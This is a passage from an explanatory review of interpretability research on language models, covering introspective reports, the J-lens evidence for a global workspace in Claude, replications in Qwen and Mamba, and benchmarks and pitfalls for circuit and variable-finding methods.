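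The disagreement is partly about definitions. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues also require the model to have a state that represents something about another of its states. They note that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length, and its reports would be accurate and grounded even though it wouldn't be monitoring itself in this sense. The gate heads make it unlikely that the model translates an injection directly into a position label, because information about the position isn't enough to produce a report. But a simple threshold could also work as a gate, so the gate heads don't show that the model represents its own state.

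### Reports about a learned preference

Injections are artificial, and a model might report them through a mechanism it never uses for its ordinary states. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) instead trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for fictitious characters. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to product attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data included only the choices, and the researchers later asked the model to state the weights.

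The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. At an early checkpoint, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the preference weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair were good at choosing, but only one was accurate about itself. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

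This is evidence, based on comparing components rather than trusting the report, that the report is grounded in a state the model uses. It doesn't satisfy Singh and colleagues' stricter condition, since a model could use the same stored preference for both tasks without representing that it has that preference.

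## A global workspace

Language models, like people, can report some of their internal states but not others. People can say what they plan to cook, for example, but not how they keep their balance while cooking. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, tries to explain this difference in people. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude models have developed something like a global workspace.

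According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. The workspace is a small shared channel between them. Information that enters it becomes available to all the processors, so a person can talk about it, reason with it and apply it to a new task. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of this in the brain. One is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain sight. The other is *ignition*, in which activity rises suddenly and spreads widely once a stimulus is strong enough to enter the workspace, instead of growing in proportion to the stimulus.

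The theory concerns access, meaning which information a system can report and reason with. Philosophers distinguish access from subjective experience, though they disagree about whether either can exist without the other. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### Why the architecture could not settle the question

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) recounts two places where researchers had already suggested a transformer might have a workspace. One is the residual stream, which resembles a shared channel. The other is attention, which resembles a mechanism that sends selected information around the network.

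Anthropic published Dehaene and Naccache's essay in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses. In another response, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long list four conditions for a workspace. The system needs specialised modules, a workspace too small to hold all their output, a way of broadcasting the workspace's contents to every module, and a way of selecting new contents that depends on the current ones.

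The residual stream meets the broadcast condition too easily. Later layers can read anything that a component writes there, including routine details such as a word's part of speech, so nothing has been selected. Attention is selective, but each head makes its own selection, and a head can carry routine details as readily as a plan. An untrained transformer has the same stream and the same heads, although it can't reason about anything. If a trained model has a workspace, there must be evidence in its weights and activations that it treats a small part of the stream's content differently from the rest.

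### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for that part by starting from one feature of conscious access, that people can put its contents into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the stream at position t affects the stream after the last layer, at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

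Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The matrix Jₗ converts a vector from layer ℓ into the form it would typically take after the last layer. The unembedding matrix U then turns it into scores for words:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(U norm(Jₗ hₗ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step. If Jₗ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. The average matters because the effect of a change depends on the prompt's subject. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. Over many unrelated texts, such effects should largely cancel out, leaving the model's general tendency to say "spider".

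Each single-token word in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space is not a separate region of the stream, because there are more J-lens vectors than the stream has dimensions and together they can cover all of it.

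### Five properties

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five properties that people associate with conscious access. Most of the tests swap two concepts, s and t. If V is a matrix whose columns are their J-lens vectors, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the edit is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

The two numbers in c are the amounts of each concept in the stream, and σ swaps them. If the stream contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it will contain 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" afterwards. The swap doesn't change anything at right angles to the two vectors. The results in the table are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

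| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. Swap the item for another. | The new item is among the top five outputs in 88% of trials |
| Control on request | The model works out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. | The lens shows "nine", then "seven" in later layers |
| Internal reasoning | Swap the unstated middle step of a question, such as "spider" in "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs". | The model gives the answer for the new concept in 70% of 50 questions |
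| Flexible use | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents. | The answer changes as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with an edit of double strength |
| Selectivity | Swap a concept in tasks that use it deliberately and in routine tasks. | Only the deliberate tasks change |

The first result is not very surprising, since the researchers chose these directions for their effect on what the model says. The third is more informative. To check whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept, they built a vector for each unstated step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part, with about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder while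 holding the relevant J-space contents at their normal values, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers converting the concept back into J-space form.

Flexible use has the weakest support. More than half of the ordinary swaps failed, most often for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that don't match single words.

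### Swapping Spanish for French

The test of selectivity used eight passages, each in a language that the text did not name. In one example, the researchers followed a Spanish passage with a question and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at every token of the question. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected when the passage contained a sentence in French.

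The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all these tasks, so one could not tell from a readout whether the model was using it. To continue the text, the model can also draw on the Spanish words themselves, which the edit did not change. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation does not depend on the concept "Spanish" at the question's tokens, but it does not rule out other uses of the J-space.

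In a second experiment, the researchers edited every position. Models track line length to break lines in the right place. When a model was continuing a text with regular line breaks, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the break, which is almost inevitable if there are no numbers to swap. But when the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model seems to bring a routine quantity into the J-space when a question requires it.

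### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They kept vectors for words among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid removing its upcoming output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the model remained fluent.

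On a larger set of 14 tasks, scores hardly changed for judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice exam questions and finding answers in a passage. Scores for translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores on school maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, which fits the idea that writing them down replaces some of what the J-space does.

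The researchers interpret the pattern as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In most of the tasks where performance held up, the model chose among options or copied from a text, whereas in those where performance dropped sharply, it had to produce its own answer. TriviaQA and the multiple-choice exam MMLU both test facts, but only TriviaQA performance fell badly. The ablation may have contributed to this difference because it left in place words the model was about to say but removed words it would need a few tokens later.

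It also made models write in a flatter, more mechanical way when asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, while random changes of the same size had little effect. But their descriptions of an imagined person's experience changed in the same way, so the effect is not specific to reports about themselves.

### Layers, MLP amplification and broadcast heads

The J-space is a set of directions, so a mapping onto components has to identify which layers, MLP layers and heads handle those directions differently from other directions.

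**Layers.** Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Up to about layer 38, the lens shows mostly noise, and after about layer 92 it mainly shows the next token. In between, the same concepts tend to persist from one token to the next. The early boundary could be an artefact, since the lens relates every layer to the last one and may fail for layers far from it. A test that did not rely on the lens also found a change near layer 38. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries:

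e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from country B to country A as α rose. From around layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to country B and then switched abruptly to country A.

**Capacity.** About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at one position in the middle layers. They explain less than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explain, and they don't amount to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the list consisted of animals, nearly all 80 animal words were present within the first few items, including ones the model had not read yet. The model apparently represented the category through its members.

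**MLP layers.** To test for broadcast, the researchers fed single directions v into the next MLP layer and compared the size of its output with that for random directions r:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(r)‖

The gain rose to about ten for J-lens vectors in the middle layers but stayed near one for the directions that individual neurons write. These figures are only a rough guide to a running model's behavior, because the test presents each direction alone and a real activation mixes many.

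The researchers also scored attention heads from their value and output matrices, much as Elhelo and Geva did with their MAPS method. One score measures how strongly a head transmits J-lens vectors, and the other measures how faithfully, for example whether the vector for "spider" comes out closer to "spider" than to other words. They ranked each head on both scores, kept the worse rank, and called the top 1% in the workspace layers "broadcast heads".

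Removing the broadcast heads changed the contents of the J-space more than removing random heads from the same layers. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in a readout remained, compared with 86% for the controls. The model's top next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the controls. The clearest effect was on injected concepts. The rate at which the model named them dropped from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the control heads did not lower it.

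The researchers chose the heads independently of that task, so this is stronger evidence than an ablation of heads selected for their effect on it. But the test only measures naming a concept rather than noticing one, because the researchers had already written the start of the answer, in which the model claims to have detected a thought. They also injected J-lens vectors, which they had chosen the heads for carrying. The injection was in the user's message, and only attention could carry it from there to the answer. The experiment shows that a few heads do most to carry the injected vectors to the answer, but a vector outside the J-space might need those heads too.

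### How closely it matches the theory

Dehaene and Naccache developed the best-known account of how the brain might implement a workspace. They regard the J-space as a close parallel but describe several differences.

**Dedicated neurons.** Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts workspace neurons with long connections, concentrated in certain regions of the brain. The J-space has no dedicated neurons. Superposition allows its directions to use the same neurons as everything else in the model, so a researcher could not remove the workspace by removing a particular set of neurons. Dehaene and Naccache do not think this matters for whether machines can have conscious processing, and they suggest checking whether the brain also uses overlapping directions.

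In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions, and this recurrence can keep a thought active. In a transformer, information passes through the layers once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a stack of layers can do whatever a recurrent network does in as many steps as the stack has layers, because a recurrent network is a stack whose layers share weights. For longer reasoning, the model can write tokens and read them back. They concede that this loop carries far less information than the brain's connections, and that they don't know whether the difference matters to global workspace theory.

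**Ignition.** In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown all-or-none entry into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues later added the experiment with mixed countries, which only partly meets the objection. It shows that the model settles on one of two competing concepts. The test that Dehaene and Naccache call decisive would vary the strength of a single stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, and check whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. They had also asked whether two tasks would compete for space. The model performed moderately worse when it did arithmetic while holding a concept in mind.

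Another test that grew out of their exchange suggests that different layers of the workspace have different roles. The model read a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and was told either to name the country the passage implied or to name a different one. Removing the representation of "France" from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. Removing it from the earlier layers had almost no effect on the model's ability to name France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country. The model seems to need the earlier representation to hold back an obvious answer.

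Butlin and his co-authors accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are not yet convinced that these form a single system. Different representations could become available through separate mechanisms, and the lens would still group them, because it selects any direction with a broad effect on later words. A workspace in the theory's sense would also connect distinct modules, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found any. Butlin and his co-authors think the broadcast heads are the right kind of evidence for a unified system, but the scores are averages, so each head might carry only some of the J-space, or carry it imperfectly.

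Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate to one another. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts or predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they have not found the mechanism that determines what enters it. They also suggest that the J-space may consist of words because words are all these models produce, in which case a model that generates images might develop a partly visual workspace.

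None of this settles whether Claude has experiences, as Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), also points out. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter a workspace. Butlin and his co-authors are highly uncertain, partly because consciousness might require a living body or some other condition that the theory leaves out.

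### Do the results hold in other models?

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He reports that the core claims held up. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the model could hold a concept in mind on request to some extent. The layers fell into four or five overlapping bands, less distinct than the three in Claude. The tests of poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of the model's limits or mistakes in the replication.

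Two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. If the vector for "Paris" is close to the one for "France", swapping France for another country may change the final answer without a second step of reasoning. In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs.

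Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, turned to Mamba models, which have no attention. Each Mamba layer instead carries a recurrent state s from token to token, along the lines of

sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

where xₜ is the layer's input at token t. The researchers fitted a J-lens to this state as well as to the residual stream, then checked how well each revealed the unstated steps in six kinds of task. Combining the two worked better than the residual stream alone on at least five of the six in every Mamba model. When Mamba-2 read a question about the state where the Space Needle is, "Seattle" remained visible in the recurrent state while it disappeared from the residual stream and later came back. The recurrent state evidently does some of the work that attention does in a transformer, keeping earlier content available.

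Making the models use a swapped concept was much harder. The table includes two comparison models: Pythia, an ordinary transformer, and Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. The last column gives the range of α over which the residual stream switches from one country to the other, so a smaller number means a sharper switch.

| Model | Two-step questions right when intact | Two-step swaps that worked | Flexible-use swaps that worked | Width of switch |
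|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 19 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 13 of 192 | 0.41 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 20 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 30 of 192 | 0.30 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 25 of 90 | 7 of 90 | 12 of 192 | 0.23 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 27 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 23 of 192 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 29 of 192 | 0.37 |

The low success rates probably have little to do with the absence of attention, because Pythia did no better than the Mamba models. The smaller models all got most of the two-step questions wrong even without an edit, so there was little reasoning to redirect. In an earlier study that used a different kind of edit, Wang and Reid reported 47 successes out of 90 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

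A stronger edit, which always pushes from the old concept towards the new one, put the new concept among Mamba-2's top five outputs in 333 of 335 trials, up from 114. But on two-step questions, the models often said the new concept itself instead of using it to work out the answer. For example, if the researchers replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the answer should be "Isaac", not "Newton". In these models, a direction that controls what the model reports does not automatically feed into its reasoning, although a workspace should serve both.

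Rahbar tested for ignition in 12 models without using the J-lens. Linear probes read grammatical and other properties of a text from each layer, and a curve describes how their accuracy rises with depth:

accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

A larger β means a more sudden rise. β averaged 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models, a difference Rahbar attributes to attention acting as a global broadcast. With shuffled labels, β averaged 11.8, compared with 113.1 for the real labels, so the curves reflect real properties of the text. Three of the four predictions that Rahbar registered in advance were not confirmed, including that larger models and clearer inputs would give sharper transitions.

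The size of the gap is doubtful. Rahbar lists averages of 111.5 and 78.9 for the two Mamba models, so an overall average of the same measurements could not be as low as 68.7. Almost a quarter of the fits reached the maximum allowed value of 300. Rahbar's formula gives a transition length of about 4.39/β layers, which is 0.03 layers for the transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. Measurements taken once per layer can't distinguish between these lengths.

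Wang and Reid's figures show the opposite, with Mamba-1 switching between countries more sharply than Pythia, a transformer of the same size. However, Rahbar's curve shows how quickly information becomes readable as it passes through the layers, while Wang and Reid's shows how a layer responds as the input changes. Ignition in the brain is a sudden response to a gradual change in the stimulus, so Wang and Reid's curve is the closer match, although their study, like Rahbar's, tests a choice between two concepts rather than the strength of one.

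## Testing the methods on networks whose workings are known

Researchers don't know, independently of their methods, whether a language model has a workspace or which of its layers hold a fact, so they have no right answer to check against when two methods disagree. They can, however, test the methods on networks they built themselves, networks small enough to search completely, or random networks, which have learned nothing.

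### Networks with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable code into transformer weights, so the programmer knows what every component does. But compiled models are not very realistic, so a method that works on them might fail on a trained network.

As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow circuits from Tracr. During training, the researchers copy an intermediate value from one run of the program into another, make the corresponding swap in the network, and adjust the weights until the two outputs match. This produced the intended circuits only when they also trained the components outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. Each model still has only one circuit, whereas a language model has many. *InterpBench* therefore treats its models as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on them is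 unlikely to work on a large model.

### Finding the circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this type on the indirect object task as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Each method ranks the connections between components by importance. Its score is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

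The true circuits of ordinary models are unknown, so for these models the benchmark measures faithfulness instead. Faithfulness is rescaled like a patching effect, so that 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the intact model's score. The researchers averaged the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes. The table shows both measures on the indirect object task. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, which is much faster than patching itself.

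| Method | Known circuit: score (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: gap (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B: gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
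| Comparing vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching each connection in turn gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but it tended to rank true connections below the others in the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples. The method also tests each connection alone, so it can misjudge connections that work together.

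The two measures also disagree elsewhere in the table. Comparing vectors without any intervention produced unfaithful circuits, yet it found the true connections about as well as some versions of attribution patching. Faithfulness scores depend on the kind of ablation, as they did for the hand-made circuit in GPT-2 small, and methods that use the same kind as the benchmark's tests have an advantage. One known circuit is little evidence, and small differences mean little, since random rankings scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5. Still, these results are no reason to assume that the most faithful circuit is the true one.

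In a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

### Finding a variable

The benchmark's other half tests how well methods find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in addition. For example, 17 + 25 requires a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If a model stores the carry in some direction of its activations, copying that direction's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

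Distributed alignment search (DAS) performed best overall. It learns a rotation of the activation for which swapping a few of the new coordinates has the predicted effect. On easy science questions, DAS had an average score of 76% across layers for locating Gemma 2 2B's representation of the right answer's position. Selecting individual coordinates of the activation scored 63%, and selecting features of a sparse autoencoder scored 54%.

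No method clearly found the carry variable. DAS reached 65% at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and scores in Gemma were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may encode it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in a closely related Llama model would fit the first explanation, because rules that work in parallel don't need a carry. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows whether or how these models represent a carry.

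In the later competition, methods that were not limited to rotations scored substantially higher. They may have found variables that DAS had missed, or a more flexible method may be able to score high whatever the model does.

### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined the second possibility. Let φ be a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new set of coordinates. If h is the activation on one input and h_s the activation on another, a swap has three steps:

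1. Compute φ(h) and φ(h_s).
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of φ(h) with those of φ(h_s).
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation, and let the network continue.

In DAS, φ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The most important condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. Every layer then retains the whole input in some form, so a flexible enough φ can extract the input and carry out the algorithm itself.

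The problem also occurs in practice. The researchers took a simple algorithm for the indirect object task, which checks whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and looked for it in Pythia models. When φ was a small neural network, they got near-perfect scores in a 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training and even before training began. The model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. They also found matches in two smaller models that never learned the task. When φ was a rotation, the score rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

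In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the formula "(p and q) or (q and r)" and another to use "q and (p or r)". By the distributive law, the two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ. When φ was a rotation, the correct formula scored close to 100% in both networks, and the incorrect one scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. When φ was flexible, both formulas scored close to 100% in both networks.

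Restricting φ to rotations therefore made it possible to distinguish correct accounts of the network from incorrect ones. But this was an easy case for rotations, because training had placed the intermediate values in fixed neurons. A rotation would miss a value that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible φ should be.

Testing on new cases helps expose false matches. When the test sentences used names that were not in the data used to fit φ, the match disappeared in the untrained model but remained in the trained one. The benchmark's final test for the indirect object task also uses new names, so it should catch some false matches.

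### Patching a direction that does nothing

Rotations can mislead too. Researchers often patch only a single direction v instead of a component's whole activation. If A and B are the activations on two prompts and v has length 1, they change B to

B′ = B + (v · A − v · B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the answer can then change to the one for the first prompt even if the model doesn't use v to represent the difference between the prompts.

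Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers read only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, so the prompts differ only in the number that has no effect on the answer. Let v be the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes. The projection on v is 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so patching B to match A along v adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to B's activation. The result is (0, 1), and the answer changes because the second number is now 1, a value neither prompt produces. Copying the whole activation from A would have left the second number at 0 and the answer unchanged.

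Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. They expect many such pairs in MLP layers. These layers have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so their second matrix must map many directions to zero. In GPT-2 small, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name, even though that layer contributes very little to the circuit. The researchers also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, which held up in further tests.

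The illusion may also explain why editing a fact works at layers where tracing finds no sign of it. Patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes, so an edit could activate a dormant direction in a layer that never stored the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under it. They attribute the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They also argue that an explanation from DAS is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model.

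The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. In the example above, v controls the answer, so it would satisfy someone who wants to steer the model. But it is no use for a mapping, which is a claim about what the model does when nobody intervenes. To support a mapping, the part of v that later layers can read should also differ between the prompts without intervention, and patching the whole component should have some effect, unless another component compensates.

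### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for false positives.

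The equivalent for a neural network is to apply a method to the same architecture with random weights. If B is the number of random networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper used 100 random networks to check three common uses of probes.

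| Property | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Location of a place | Pythia 160M | The last layers clearly beat the random networks, but the embeddings already held much of the information |

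Much of the information a probe needs to detect sentiment may already be in the words themselves, and it can survive a pass through random layers. These results therefore don't show that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment. Comparing trained layers with random ones separates what the trained layers add from what the input supplies, which a baseline of guessing can't do. Other controls are narrower, such as randomising a single block of layers to test whether a result depends on that block.

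### Many explanations for one small network

A random baseline can't choose between two explanations that both beat it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how many explanations a single network allows. They trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search to compute logic functions. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways:

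- **Circuit first.** They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations, in which every neuron acts as a logic gate, for a total of about 45,500.
- **Algorithm first.** They started from just two formulas for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to neurons so that every swap of intermediate values had the predicted effect.

A second network of the same design shows where the interpretations come from. One of its circuits has 24 possible interpretations. The circuit's first layer has two neurons, P and Q. Each interpretation needs a cut-off above which a neuron counts as 1, and two cut-offs are possible for P.

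| Number of inputs that are 1 | P's activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between the two | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

P means "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. The same is true of Q, whose cut-offs are 0.230 and 0.693. In one interpretation, P means "not both" and Q means "neither", while in another the meanings are swapped.

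The second layer has two neurons, R and S. In several interpretations, R is 1 when the inputs are equal, and S is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output could then be "not R" or "S and not R". These formulas give different results only when R and S are both 0, which no input produces. A researcher could distinguish them by forcing S to 0 when exactly one input is 1. The output would then be 1 under "not R" and 0 under "S and not R".

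The counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. P's activation falls as more inputs become 1, and describing it that way would cover both of its readings. Some of the formulas counted as separate algorithms are also nearly the same, such as "at least one but not both" and "neither both nor none".

Even so, the number of explanations grew quickly with size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No trained network had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Language models learn far more tasks, which may limit the possible explanations, but they are also far larger, and nobody can search them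 exhaustively.

### Narrowing the choice

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always single out one circuit. In the OR case, where either of two copies of the input is enough, a circuit containing only the first copy and a circuit containing only the second both reproduce the output perfectly and are the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that interventions can rule out both. If a researcher forces the first copy to 1, the output becomes 1 whatever the input, which wouldn't happen in a circuit containing only the second copy. Forcing the second copy to 1 rules out the other circuit in the same way, so only the circuit with both copies remains. When at least one candidate fits every test perfectly, adding tests can only narrow the set of candidates that do. In a large network, however, researchers may not know which intervention would separate the candidates.

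The timing of predictions also matters, because with thousands of candidates available, one will probably fit any given result afterwards. Psychologists responded to a similar problem by registering predictions before collecting data, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same for interpretability. Rahbar's study of ignition is one example of preregistration in interpretability.

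More than one of the remaining explanations may be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. Once researchers have fixed the question, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error, which explanation is best is a matter of fact. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

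Reporting every interpretation can also show what they have in common. The 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit differ on which first-layer neuron means "neither" and on what the second layer does, but in all of them P and Q together represent "not both" and "neither". These interpretations therefore support mapping the two meanings to the pair, but not mapping either meaning to a single neuron.
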